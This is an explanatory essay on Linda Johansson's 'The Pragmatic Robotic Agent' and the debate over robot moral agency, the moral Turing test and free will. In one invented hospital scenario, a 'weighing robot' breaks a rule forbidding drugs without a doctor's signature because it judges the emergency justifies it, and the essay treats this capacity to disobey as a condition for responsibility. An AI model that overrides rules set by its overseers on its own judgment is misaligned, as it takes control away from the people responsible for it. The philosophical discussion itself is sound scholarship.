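# Linda Johansson's "The Pragmatic Robotic Agent" on when to treat robots as agents

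## The paper and the question it asks

"The Pragmatic Robotic Agent" is a philosophical article about whether a robot can be an agent in the sense that matters for responsibility. Linda Johansson, then a researcher in robot ethics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published it in 2013 in *Techné*, a journal for the philosophy of technology (volume 17, issue 3, starting on page 295). She asks whether robots can have free will in the same sense in which we take people to have it when a court holds them responsible. Her answer is that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial for a robot's agency. For now, this can be read as governing one's own relation to rules and standards instead of merely executing them.

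This question and answer come from the summary of Paper V in Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* (2013), a collection of seven papers. The summary doesn't name a journal, but Paper V has the same subject and year as the *Techné* article, and the two are very probably the same text. Papers I and II are about robots in war. Paper III is about whether the ethics of care, a moral theory built around caring for others, would suit robots that look after people. In Papers VI and VII, Johansson develops ways of assessing technologies that may disrupt a society. Papers IV and V are about agency and responsibility, which she approaches through consciousness in Paper IV and free will in Paper V. In Paper IV, she proposes that we consider robots agents if they can behave as if they were agents in a moral version of the Turing test. She had already made this proposal in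 an article, *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010), which she also included in an earlier thesis, *Robots and Moral Agency* (2011).

The papers on war help explain why responsibility for robots seemed pressing to her. At the time, people still steered military drones from a distance. In *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, an article by KTH's news service, Johansson describes how that might end without anyone deciding that it should. An armed force might give one operator two drones instead of one to save money. People tend to rely on technology anyway, and when a decision has to be made very quickly, the operator can easily leave it to the machine. "Man becomes the weakest link," she says. If the machine then kills the wrong person, the operator did not choose the target, and it is no longer obvious whom to blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody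 can fairly be blamed for what a machine has done.

### Agents, moral agents and two kinds of responsibility

Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean a being with the capacity to act, where acting has to do with intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also mentions a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about a change is an agent, including acid acting on metal and the tide acting on a beach. Suppose you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. You didn't mean to alert the burglar, but you still did it, because you did it by intentionally turning on the light. If a short circuit had turned on the light, the burglar would have been alerted but nobody would have acted. An agent in the narrower sense acts, rather than merely having events happen to it or through it.

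A moral agent is an agent whose actions can be right or wrong, and which may be a candidate for praise or blame. A cat stalking a bird is plausibly an agent, but few people think it wrongs the bird.

Responsibility also has two senses. Being causally responsible for a harm means having caused it, as ice on a road may cause a crash. Being morally responsible means being the proper target of praise or blame. Even a moral agent can be causally responsible for a harm without being morally responsible for it. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong tablet because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has caused the harm, but she is not to blame because she could not have foreseen it.

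Many writers in the debate about machines hold that moral agency is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, according to *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), a critical review of that debate by the Gothenburg philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe. Some writers credit machines with moral agency but deny that machines are responsible for anything. So accepting that robots can be moral agents may not mean accepting that they can be responsible. Johansson goes further in her 2010 article, which proposes that we hold a robot morally responsible for its actions once it passes the moral Turing test.

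### Two accounts of what a moral agent needs

Behdadi and Munthe divide the debate into two main views. On the standard view, a moral agent must have rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be that agent. On the functionalist view, the right behaviour and reactions are enough, whatever produces them. Søvik (2022) uses the same labels and division in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*.

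An imaginary robot will help to compare the two. It carries medicines round a hospital ward at night, and one night it gives a patient a double dose.

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), sets out the traditional account as five conditions that behaviour must meet to be an action, and so a fit object of moral evaluation:

1. There is an agent with an internal state, consisting of beliefs, desires and other mental states. One of these must be an intending to act, and together they give the agent a reason for acting.
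2. There is an outward, bodily event: the agent does something.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a patient, in the philosopher's sense of someone or something that can be harmed or helped.

Behdadi and Munthe run the last two together as an effect of moral importance, and so arrive at four.

The ward robot meets conditions 2 to 5 fairly easily. Its arm sets down a cup of tablets, changes inside its computer cause that movement, the tablets reach somebody, and that person falls ill. Johnson accepts that computer systems in general can meet these conditions, and one of her examples is a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But she thinks they fail condition 1, because computers have no mental states. Even if we could construe some of their states as mental, she argues, they would still lack intendings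 to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom. So on her account, although the double dose happened through the robot, the robot did not give it in the morally relevant sense.

Johnson still considers the robot morally relevant. Her article is subtitled "Moral entities but not moral agents", and she treats computers as components of human action, so anyone judging the double dose should look at the designer, the machine and the user together. She argues that machines are not agents because they lack minds and because they lack freedom. Johansson's Papers IV and V take up one of these arguments each, though she may not have planned them as a reply.

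Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders ask for much less in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the best-known statement of the functionalist view. They look for three features:

- interactivity: the agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The ward robot is interactive because it stops when a patient walks in front of it. It is autonomous in the rather thin sense that it sets off on its round at two in the morning without anyone pressing a button. Johansson's idea of autonomy with respect to norms is different and more demanding. The robot is also adaptable, because after finding the same patient asleep for several nights, it moves her to the end of the round.

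Whether the robot has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to use in describing a system. A nurse watching the ward sees a robot that changes its habits, while an engineer reading the code may see a fixed program updating a stored number. At the engineer's level, the robot may not be adaptable.

So far this makes the robot an agent. Behdadi and Munthe present the three features as conditions for moral agency, but Floridi and Sanders add morality separately, as a threshold on whatever the observer can measure. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. If we set the threshold at the prescribed dose, the ward robot is a moral agent and has done evil. Floridi and Sanders separate an agent's morality from its responsibility, so on their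 account an artificial agent can be a source of evil without being a fit target for blame. They accept that this makes the class of moral agents much larger, with room for software, animals and organisations.

The two accounts agree on everything that a camera on the ward could record. They disagree about Johnson's first condition, and how far they disagree depends on what beliefs and desires are. One can understand these as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. Behdadi and Munthe point out that a system may then be rational within the narrow field it was built for, as with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On this reading, the ward robot comes closer to meeting condition 1 than Johnson allows. Two disagreements would remain. One is about consciousness, which Behdadi and Munthe take Johnson to require, although her list mentions only mental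 states. The other is whether a machine that people designed can be the source of its own actions.

### What "pragmatic" means

Johnson observes that anyone who believes computers can be moral agents can either reject and replace the traditional account of moral agency, or accept it and show that computers meet its conditions. Floridi and Sanders take the first approach. Johansson's is closer to the second, but she changes what counts as showing that a condition is met.

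Johansson starts from the premise that we should use the same criteria for robots as for humans. We decide whether a person is a moral agent by looking at her behaviour and the reasons she gives for her judgments, and working out from these whether she understood the situation. We do not inspect her mind, and Johansson argues that doing so would not help, because it is impossible to decide who actually understands a moral situation and who merely handles the words correctly. If we required robots to prove real understanding, we would be asking for proof that no human has ever given.

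Paper V applies the same policy to free will, and its mention of a court of law indicates how. Presumably the reasoning is that a court treats most adults as having acted freely without first refuting determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. If it had to refute determinism first, it could convict nobody. The court must therefore be relying on a more modest sense of freedom, and the paper would apply that sense to robots.

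Johansson uses "pragmatic" to refer to the standards we use in practice, and she starts from the criteria by which we already judge people. The word does not signal allegiance to pragmatism, the school of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, which ties meaning and truth to practical consequences, and her summaries of her papers on agency do not appeal to that school. Her usage also differs from the "pragmatic approach" in *Sharing moral responsibility with robots*, which treats responsibility as a mechanism for regulating a society. On that approach, we have reason to call a machine responsible for a task if it handles the task intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions.

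Johansson's view is closer to that of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe note the similarity. I think the two views differ in purpose, since Dennett's is about prediction and Johansson's is about blame. We often predict what a chess program will do by asking what it "wants", but nobody thinks of blaming it.

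It is less clear whether a robot that meets the practical standard really has a mind, in Johansson's view, or whether we should only treat it as if it had one. Her thesis describes the approach of Paper IV as functionalistic. Behdadi and Munthe, who discuss the 2010 article, instead list her among the writers who think phenomenal consciousness essential to moral agency, though they say elsewhere that she accepts only that it "maybe" is. They see three ways to read her:

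- Consciousness is something over and above its outward signs, but in practice we need attend only to the signs.
- Consciousness simply is the presence of those signs.
- She leaves the nature of consciousness open and makes only the practical point.

They prefer the last reading because it commits her to the least. It also fits the wording of the thesis, which says how we should regard robots that behave like agents and makes no claim about what goes on inside them.

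The choice of reading matters for a robot that behaves impeccably but feels nothing. For Floridi and Sanders, calling such a robot a moral agent would not be a mistake, because they do not require feeling. If Johansson keeps consciousness as a condition and treats behaviour as evidence of it, we would wrongly call the robot a moral agent. She would have us accept that risk because we already take it when we judge other people.

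The ward robot would fall well short of her standard. It changes its own rounds and can harm a patient, which is enough for Floridi and Sanders. But if a nurse asks why it gave the second dose, it cannot give reasons, and a person who couldn't give any would not convince us that she had understood what she was doing.

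## How to judge whether a robot understands a moral situation

A ward robot that could explain the second dose would be harder to dismiss. Johansson argues in *The Functional Morality of Robots* that we should take such explanations as seriously as we take a person's. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. We should use the same criteria for robots as for humans when we ascribe moral responsibility.
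2. With humans, we judge understanding by behaviour and reasons.
3. A robot that passes a moral Turing test does as well on both counts as a human who understands.
4. So we should hold a robot that passes the test morally responsible for its actions.

Step 3 is a reconstruction. Johansson's abstract goes straight from step 2 to step 4, but the argument needs something like step 3. She supports the argument by saying that nobody can decide who really understands a moral situation, that a human mind might move into a computer, and that aliens might turn out to be robots.

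### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with one about a game. In the version for people, which Proudfoot describes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to find out which is the man, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. In Turing's test, a computer takes the man's place.

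Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the imitation game in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, judges discuss right and wrong with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if they cannot tell its answers from the person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) that a machine could fail this test by answering too well. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore added a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give a practical reason for preferring this version in *Issues in robot ethics* (2015): a machine that merely matched us would be as fallible as we are.

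Suppose an examiner writes to two hidden respondents, a nurse and a more talkative successor of the ward robot. The examiner asks what they would do if a dying man refused his sleeping tablet because he wanted a clear head when his wife came at six. One respondent writes, "I'd leave it. The tablet is for his comfort, and he has told us what he wants more." The examiner then changes the case so that the tablet is an antibiotic and the man refuses it because he believes the pharmacist is poisoning him. "I still wouldn't force it on him," the same respondent writes, "but I'd wake the doctor, because I'm not sure he's really deciding about the antibiotic."

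The second answer is more informative because a respondent who had only stored the rule that patients may refuse medicine would have had no reason to wake anybody. If the robot wrote both answers, it gave the kind of evidence we accept from people.

It shouldn't matter to Johansson whether the examiner could tell that the robot wrote the answers. A nurse's strong accent may show that she is a foreigner, but we don't conclude from it that she doesn't understand her patients. Since Johansson's criteria are behaviour and reasons, the comparative version of the test seems to suit her better, although her abstract mentions only "a moral version of the Turing Test".

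### The Chinese room

Johansson's first supporting argument is that we cannot decide who understands a moral situation semantically and who understands it only syntactically. These terms recall the philosopher John Searle's article *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* cites. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. The man looks up the shapes, writes out the shapes that the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker. The man has mastered the syntax (the rules for handling the symbols) but does not grasp the semantics (what the symbols are about). Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so it could pass Turing's test without understanding anything.

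Johansson can grant Searle all of this and still point out that people outside the room can't tell whether the man inside understands Chinese. A hospital likewise can't tell whether its nurse understands why a patient's refusal matters or has just memorized an excellent rulebook.

Searle answered this kind of argument by saying that the problem is what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That may be a fair point about the nature of understanding, but a hospital deciding whether to blame somebody still needs to know what evidence to use.

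A better objection is that we have more evidence about other people than their behaviour. Each of us knows one human mind from the inside, and other people have similar brains and grew up in similar ways. A robot, by contrast, may give good answers only because engineers built it to produce them. If two students handed in identical exam papers, but one had seen the model answers beforehand, we would apply the same criterion to both, whether they understand the subject, but we would want more evidence from the student who had seen the answers. Premise 1 may therefore be true even if robots need to pass a harder test than people do. The objection weakens as the examination gets longer and its questions get harder to prepare for, because model answers help little with a question that nobody foresaw.

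### A mind in a computer, and robots from space

Johansson's abstract names her other two examples without developing them, so the following is a reconstruction. Suppose technicians transfer a dishonest accountant's mind into a computer. She still remembers her fraud, makes the same excuses for it and plans another fraud. It would be odd if the transfer ended her responsibility. If it didn't, then something made of silicon can be morally responsible, and we can't exclude robots merely because of what they are made of.

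Searle would reply that the technicians had copied the accountant's program but not her understanding. The example persuades only those who already think that a mind can survive such a move. Even if it can, the accountant has a human past and we knew her before the transfer, neither of which is true of a newly built robot. The example therefore supports the claim that a machine could be responsible, but it does little to show that passing a test is good enough evidence that one is.

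The example of aliens is more useful to Johansson here. Suppose visitors from another planet have lived among us for years. They make promises and usually keep them, and when they break one, we complain and they apologise. Then a doctor opens one up after an accident and finds circuits. Most of us would probably go on holding them to their promises. This suggests we had been relying on their conduct and reasons all along, without ever checking what was inside.

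But what the doctor finds could reasonably change our minds. If the visitors contained only a gigantic list of prepared replies, we might decide that nobody had ever promised us anything. So what is inside them matters to our practice. We ignore it because we assume it contains nothing like that, and with people that assumption has been safe.

### Evidence or a new concept

Floridi and Sanders also start from the fact that nobody has direct access to another agent's mental states, and they conclude that moral agency should not require such states. Behdadi and Munthe distinguish Johansson's argument from this one and call it epistemological, meaning that it is about what we can know. In their reading, she still requires mental states, but proposes that we view anything that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them.

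Behdadi and Munthe think that Johansson's argument weakens the case for changing the concept. Floridi and Sanders's proposal is attractive partly because it drops a requirement that we never check directly, but the change makes no practical difference if we can keep the ordinary concept and go on judging by the signs. Behdadi and Munthe respond similarly to the argument that we need to regard machines as moral agents to benefit from them in medicine or war, since viewing them as if they were moral agents would work just as well.

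Johansson's policy may also ease a worry about how machines will affect our moral vocabulary. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Beavers observes that we now call phones smart without meaning that they are thoughtful or wise, and he suspects that computational accounts of thinking don't need the older words "thoughtful" and "wise". Behdadi and Munthe read him as arguing that accepting moral agents without subjective mental states would mean giving up the core of human morality, though they say they can't follow his reasons. His objection applies less obviously to Johansson than to Floridi and Sanders, because she leaves the concept of a moral agent unchanged.

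The wording of Johansson's first support counts against one of Behdadi and Munthe's three readings of her. On that reading, consciousness is nothing more than its outward signs. If she thought the same about understanding, it would be easy to decide who actually understands, because anyone who shows the signs would. But she holds that it is impossible to decide. The cautious reading that Behdadi and Munthe prefer does not have this difficulty.

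Behdadi and Munthe also argue, on ethical grounds, that it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it isn't one than to exclude a real one. This precaution looks less safe when we are deciding whom to blame, because blaming a machine by mistake could let off a person who deserved the blame.

### What passing the test would show

Aharoni and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of either version. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model and now several generations old. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were seriously wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters chose the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first answer, which they had limited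 to 600 characters.

They then showed the ten pairs to a representative sample of American adults and included 286 of them in the analysis. The participants first compared the two answers in each pair without being told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. They rated the author of GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and as a better person, and they agreed with its answers more often. Their ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not reliably differ. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but not large. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 10 means preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs, the median score for overall quality was 1.4, which was enough for GPT-4 to pass the comparative test.

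The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked them which one. About 80% of the participants chose correctly more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. This is weak evidence against its moral understanding, because the researchers had not asked it to write like a student. When they asked participants how the answers differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

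GPT-4's success in the comparative test is also weaker evidence than Johansson needs. The participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the test didn't show whether GPT-4 would have revised a verdict when the facts changed, as the respondent did with the antibiotic. GPT-4 also hadn't done anything it could be responsible for, apart from writing the answers. One result does fit her view. The participants thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious (2.28 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5), but leaned towards holding AI systems responsible for the information they share (3.52). Some participants, however, may have been thinking of the companies behind the systems.

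Even a thorough conversation with a robot doesn't show how it acts. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* raises this objection to the test of Allen and his co-authors, arguing that morality is mainly about actions and that someone can talk well about honesty and still cheat. Johansson can reply that her second premise covers behaviour as well as reasons, but she then needs a test that also covers conduct. Observing the robot on its night rounds for several months would be more convincing than questioning it for an afternoon.

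Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that we can judge both humans and robots only by their performance, but they regard passing the test as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. Following the computer scientist Drew McDermott, they distinguish reasoning about ethics from making an ethical decision, which involves a conflict between what is right and what one wants. A robot can explain why a nurse shouldn't steal morphine without being tempted to steal any. They also expect that examiners will always be able to find cases outside the setting a robot was designed for, and that the robot will fail on them. Johansson can largely set aside this second objection, since we hold a nurse responsible for her work on the ward even if she reasons badly about the ethics of banking.

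Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, would replace the test with verification. They want engineers to build systems whose decisions explicitly represent the norms behind them, so that others can check how a system decides. Johansson could object that we don't ask this of people. But that is because we can't inspect a nurse this way, and it would be strange to ignore the inside of a robot for that reason. Courts already use more than ordinary conversation when they can, such as a psychiatrist's testimony on whether a defendant understood what he was doing. Using the same criteria for robots and people seems to allow for this extra evidence where it exists.

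In *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013), Parthemore and Whitby object to any single test. They propose to map the nature and extent of an agent's moral agency using the theory of conceptual spaces, which represents concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue and brightness for colours. Such a map could show that a robot understands harm well but fairness poorly, whereas a test would give only a pass or a fail. Johansson's question still needs a yes or no answer, because we either hold the robot responsible for the double dose or we don't. But the map could help us decide, much as we consider what a twelve-year-old understands before we blame him for a particular act.

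In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), the Norwegian philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends a more modest use of the test. He considers it a good sufficiency test, meaning that passing is enough to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally, though one that fails may also be acting morally. That allowance is sensible given how GPT-4 failed. Diane Proudfoot replied in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn responded in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

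Proudfoot argued earlier that Turing's own test was not a test of behaviour. On her reading, which Wheeler (2020) discusses in *Deceptive Appearances*, whether a machine thinks depends partly on how we respond to it. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, presents this view alongside two others. On the behaviourist view, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, and on the inductive view, success in the test is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. Applied to the moral test, the inductive view fits Johansson's position best, at least if she holds that understanding may be more than its outward signs. Passing would then be evidence of moral understanding, and its strength would depend on how varied the questions were and how easily something without understanding could have answered them.

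### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Bohn defends the test without assuming that machines can be conscious. In *skeptical about conscious machines*, a University of Agder news article, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming Hamlet. Whether such a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether moral agency requires consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments in the literature that it does. One is that competent moral judgment requires feelings such as compassion. The other is that praising or blaming something is pointless if it cannot feel pride, shame or remorse.

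In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team that tries to build a moral agent and can give its robot every sophisticated capacity except consciousness. Semler thinks the team could succeed. A moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and Semler argues that none of these requires subjective experience.

The part about action bears on Johnson's condition that beliefs, desires and intentions must lie behind an action. Semler accepts that moral agents need such states but denies that the states need to feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, yet the belief has no particular feel. She can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing, and an intention is more like a plan than a sensation. Semler does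 require that the contents of these states be available to the agent's memory and reasoning.

Concepts such as democracy and equality don't seem to depend on feeling either. Pain is a harder case, because someone who has never been hurt may seem unable to fully grasp why hurting people is wrong. Semler also sets a fairly high standard for having a concept. An agent that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary must also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and an agent with moral concepts must be able to tell a moral norm from a convention.

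If Semler is right, Johansson's policy is less risky than it looked, because a robot that behaved impeccably and felt nothing might really be a moral agent. Semler doesn't endorse the moral Turing test, because a moral agent must actually have the four capacities, not just use moral words in simple ways. But an examiner can learn a good deal about whether a robot recombines its concepts or confuses cruelty with bad manners, though not, in the same way, about whether it feels anything.

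The argument about blame is more of a problem for Johansson. Behdadi and Munthe mention writers, including Champagne and Tonkens, who hold that consciousness may be necessary for moral responsibility but is not necessary for moral agency. On that view, a robot could pass the test and be a moral agent, but blaming it would still be pointless. This would undermine Johansson's conclusion in the 2010 abstract that we should hold robots that pass morally responsible, but not her conclusion in *Robots and Moral Agency*, which is only that we should consider them moral agents.

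## How to judge whether a robot acts freely

A robot that passed the moral Turing test might still not be responsible for what it did, because we would also want to know whether it acted freely. A nurse who hands over the hospital's morphine at gunpoint, for example, can understand that this is wrong and still not be to blame. Johansson discusses this question in Paper V of *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, where she means the kind of freedom that a court assumes.

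### Free will in a courtroom

If determinism is true, earlier causes fixed long ago that a thief would take a particular purse, and it is hard to see how he could have left it alone. Incompatibilists conclude that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. Some of them, called libertarians (unrelated to the political term), add that the world isn't deterministic and that people do act freely. Compatibilists think someone can act freely even if determinism is true, as long as the action comes about in the right way, for instance from the person's own reasons and not from a threat or a seizure.

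A court leaves this dispute aside. The judge may hear evidence that the thief was threatened, was sleepwalking, or was too ill to know what he was doing.

If freedom requires only what a court looks into, a deterministic program doesn't by itself prevent a robot from acting freely. It would if freedom required independence from prior causes. Adding a random number generator wouldn't help much in that case, because a robot has no more control over a random choice than over a fixed one.

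An incompatibilist could object that we can't tell from a court's procedure what the court means by freedom. Perhaps judges assume that all sane adults have libertarian free will, and so check only for exceptions such as threats. Similarly, a driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate has a brain, though driving requires one. On this view, the presumption of freedom applies to humans and can't be extended to robots.

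Johansson could argue, as she does about understanding, that it would be unfair to ask a robot to prove it has libertarian free will. Nobody knows how to check whether a thief has it, whereas we could check whether a learner driver has a brain if we ever doubted it. Behdadi and Munthe similarly ask whether we could have reason to ascribe independence to anything that shows the usual signs of it.

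Behdadi and Munthe also complain that the debate about machines neglects the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists. Most participants assume that people have free will and ask only whether a machine can be the source of its actions in a way that gives it control over them. Bringsjord argues that machines can never have free will, Moor is open to future machines having it, and Nadeau claims that only machines can be truly free. Behdadi and Munthe don't discuss Johansson's 2013 paper, although its question about courts is directly relevant to the neglect they describe.

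### Autonomy with respect to norms

Johansson's summary doesn't give the steps from her question about courts to her conclusion that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

1. When a court holds someone responsible, it treats him as having free will without first settling whether determinism is true.
2. It looks instead at whether the law could have guided him. He must have been able to grasp what the law required and to comply with it, and nothing must have forced him to break it.
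3. We should use the same criteria for robots as for humans.
4. So a robot has free will in this sense only if norms can guide it in the same way, which means that it is up to the robot whether to comply.
5. A robot that merely executes its instructions doesn't meet this condition, whereas one that is autonomous with respect to norms does.

Step 3 comes from the 2010 article, where Johansson applies it to moral responsibility. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is also the easiest to doubt, since a court might check only that nobody interfered with the defendant. But courts also seem to assume that defendants can take norms into account. Modern courts don't try dogs for biting, even when nobody provoked them, and the obvious explanation is that a dog can't take the law into account. If the absence of interference were enough, a dog would be free, and so would any robot that nobody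 had tampered with.

Roboticists and philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently. Hakli and Mäkelä explain in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that, for roboticists, an autonomous machine perceives its surroundings, learns from experience and acts without an outside operator. Philosophers mean something closer to the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law". For them, an autonomous person governs herself and has some control over her principles, values and desires. On Gerald Dworkin's account, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote, she can reflect on her preferences and either identify with them or change them.

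Autonomy with respect to norms could therefore require any of these abilities:

- The robot works out for itself how a norm applies to a new case.
- The robot decides whether to comply with the norm.
- The robot chooses which norms to live by.

Johansson's summary doesn't define the phrase, but her question about courts points to the ability to decide whether to comply with a norm. Choosing one's norms would be too strict a requirement, since courts convict people who had no say in making the law and who privately despise it. Working out how a norm applies seems too weak a requirement, because someone could do that and still be unable to act against the result. Her word "crucial" also suggests that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. A robot that could break rules but didn't understand their purpose would still fail the requirement of understanding.

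This reading has some support in Daniel Dennett's work, including "Conditions of personhood", which the thesis lists among its references. Hakli and Mäkelä report that Dennett considers higher-order intentional states, such as beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, necessary for moral responsibility. A robot that could decline to follow a norm would presumably need some of these states, because it would have to be able to question its own disposition to comply. In the 1990s, Dennett saw little evidence that robots had any.

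### Three robots and one rule

An invented example may make the condition clearer. A hospital forbids its ward robots to give any drug without a doctor's signature. One night, a patient has a severe allergic reaction and needs adrenaline within minutes. The robot has called the doctor, who isn't answering, and no nurse is on the ward. Three robots might behave as follows.

- **The fixed robot** checks for a signature, finds none and leaves the adrenaline in the cupboard.
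- **The learning robot** has worked out from nurses' corrections that a doctor's spoken order counts as a signature, and that salt water for rinsing a wound doesn't count as a drug. It classifies adrenaline as a drug, correctly, and also leaves it in the cupboard.
- **The weighing robot** recognises that the rule forbids it to give the adrenaline. It considers that the rule is there to protect patients and that this patient will probably die if it obeys. It gives the injection, and in the morning it reports that it broke the rule and explains why.

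Only the weighing robot is autonomous with respect to the rule. If the fixed robot had given the injection, the hospital would have called an engineer to repair it. The learning robot is a harder case because it is adaptable in the sense Floridi and Sanders require and applies the rule with some intelligence. Courts also convict people of negligence for applying a rule badly, such as the rule to take reasonable care, even if they never decided to break it. But we blame a negligent driver because she could have decided to take more care. The learning robot can't decide how much signatures matter, although it can improve its idea of what a signature is.

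Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, make almost the same distinction as Johansson. Following the philosopher James Moor, they hold that a machine fulfils an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. An explicit ethical agent can evaluate its actions and reason for itself about which are wrong. A toaster that electrocutes somebody hasn't attempted murder, even if it can give clever advice about breakfast. A machine whose decisions are completely predictable and controlled may be ethically competent, but they think it lacks "autonomy with respect to ethical constraints", a phrase very close to Johansson's.

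An awkward objection to this is that no robot seems able to do more than execute rules. An engineer could add one line to the fixed robot's program, telling it to ignore the signature rule in a severe allergic reaction. It would then do exactly what the weighing robot did that night, but only by executing a longer rule. The weighing robot is also executing a program, though this is less obvious.

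The same argument works against people, though. Someone who looked closely enough at a nurse deciding to break the rule would find only neurons firing, but we don't conclude that she decided nothing. It is more useful to change the case, as the examiner did with the antibiotic. Perhaps the doctor answers but is obviously drunk, or the signature is on another patient's form. The extra line of code doesn't cover these cases, but a robot that understands what signatures are for should handle most of them. We would then judge whether a robot is executing a norm or governing its relation to it by how it handles many cases.

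Dyrkolbotn and his co-authors also want a test that an outside observer can apply, since the internal logic of these machines is often too complex to follow. They propose two conditions. First, some theory of which actions are ethical must partly predict the machine's behaviour, and do so better than any other known theory. Second, it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose an action that theory counts as ethical. Together, these conditions exclude machines that act at random and machines that can't act unethically.

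The second condition seems too strict for Johansson's purposes. A nurse's colleagues may be quite certain that she will never steal morphine from a patient, but her reliability doesn't make her unfree. Her freedom depends on whether she would act differently if she had a good enough reason, such as if taking one patient's morphine were the only way to help another in agony. Someone could apply the same test to a robot, even a predictable one. A compatibilist would accept this test because it concerns how an agent responds to reasons, not whether its next move is uncertain.

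### The cost of being able to disobey

If this reading of Johansson is right, a machine must be able to break a norm before we can blame it for doing so. The weighing robot saved the patient by disobeying, but another time it might misjudge an ordinary rash and give adrenaline to someone with a weak heart. A hospital that wants a robot it can hold responsible has to accept some risk that the robot will disobey and harm a patient.

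Engineers normally try to remove such risks. Dyrkolbotn and his colleagues give the example of a robotic floor cleaner whose maker can't guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. The maker could sell it as a machine that needs supervision, or build one that can reason about toddlers and stairs. In the second case, the maker could guarantee that the robot would always take certain things into account, but not that it would never push a child. They say that if it did push one, it would need a good excuse.

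One reason to accept the risk is that the most important norms are vague and depend heavily on context, so they are of little use to a machine that can't interpret them. For example, a self-driving car may sometimes need to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and its maker probably couldn't list all such occasions in advance.

A hospital could compromise by giving the robot discretion over some norms and not others. It might let the robot decide when to wake a patient but make it physically unable to give a lethal dose. The robot could then be autonomous with respect to the norm about sleep but not the one about doses. It would deserve no credit for never poisoning anyone, just as a driver deserves none for keeping to the speed limit in a car that can't exceed it. So the more harms engineers rule out, the less anyone could praise or blame the robot for. Johansson can accept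 that, since her conclusion is about what a robot would need to be an agent and leaves open whether anyone should build one.

### The design objection

Johnson would say that even the weighing robot does not act freely. She thinks that human behaviour is non-deterministic and somewhat mysterious, and that morality makes sense only because of this. Behdadi and Munthe reply that this view leaves human agency open to the usual objections to libertarianism. They add that engineers might one day build the mysterious element into a machine.

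Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, objects more broadly to Johnson's use of "autonomy". Because she ties the word to libertarian freedom, we would have to settle the dispute about free will before we could say whether any machine was autonomous. Tollon would rather separate autonomy from moral responsibility. In his example, a human programs a drone with the location of a strike, and the drone flies there and attacks without further help, killing people who turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous in the engineers' sense, but we wouldn't hold it responsible, because the mistake was human.

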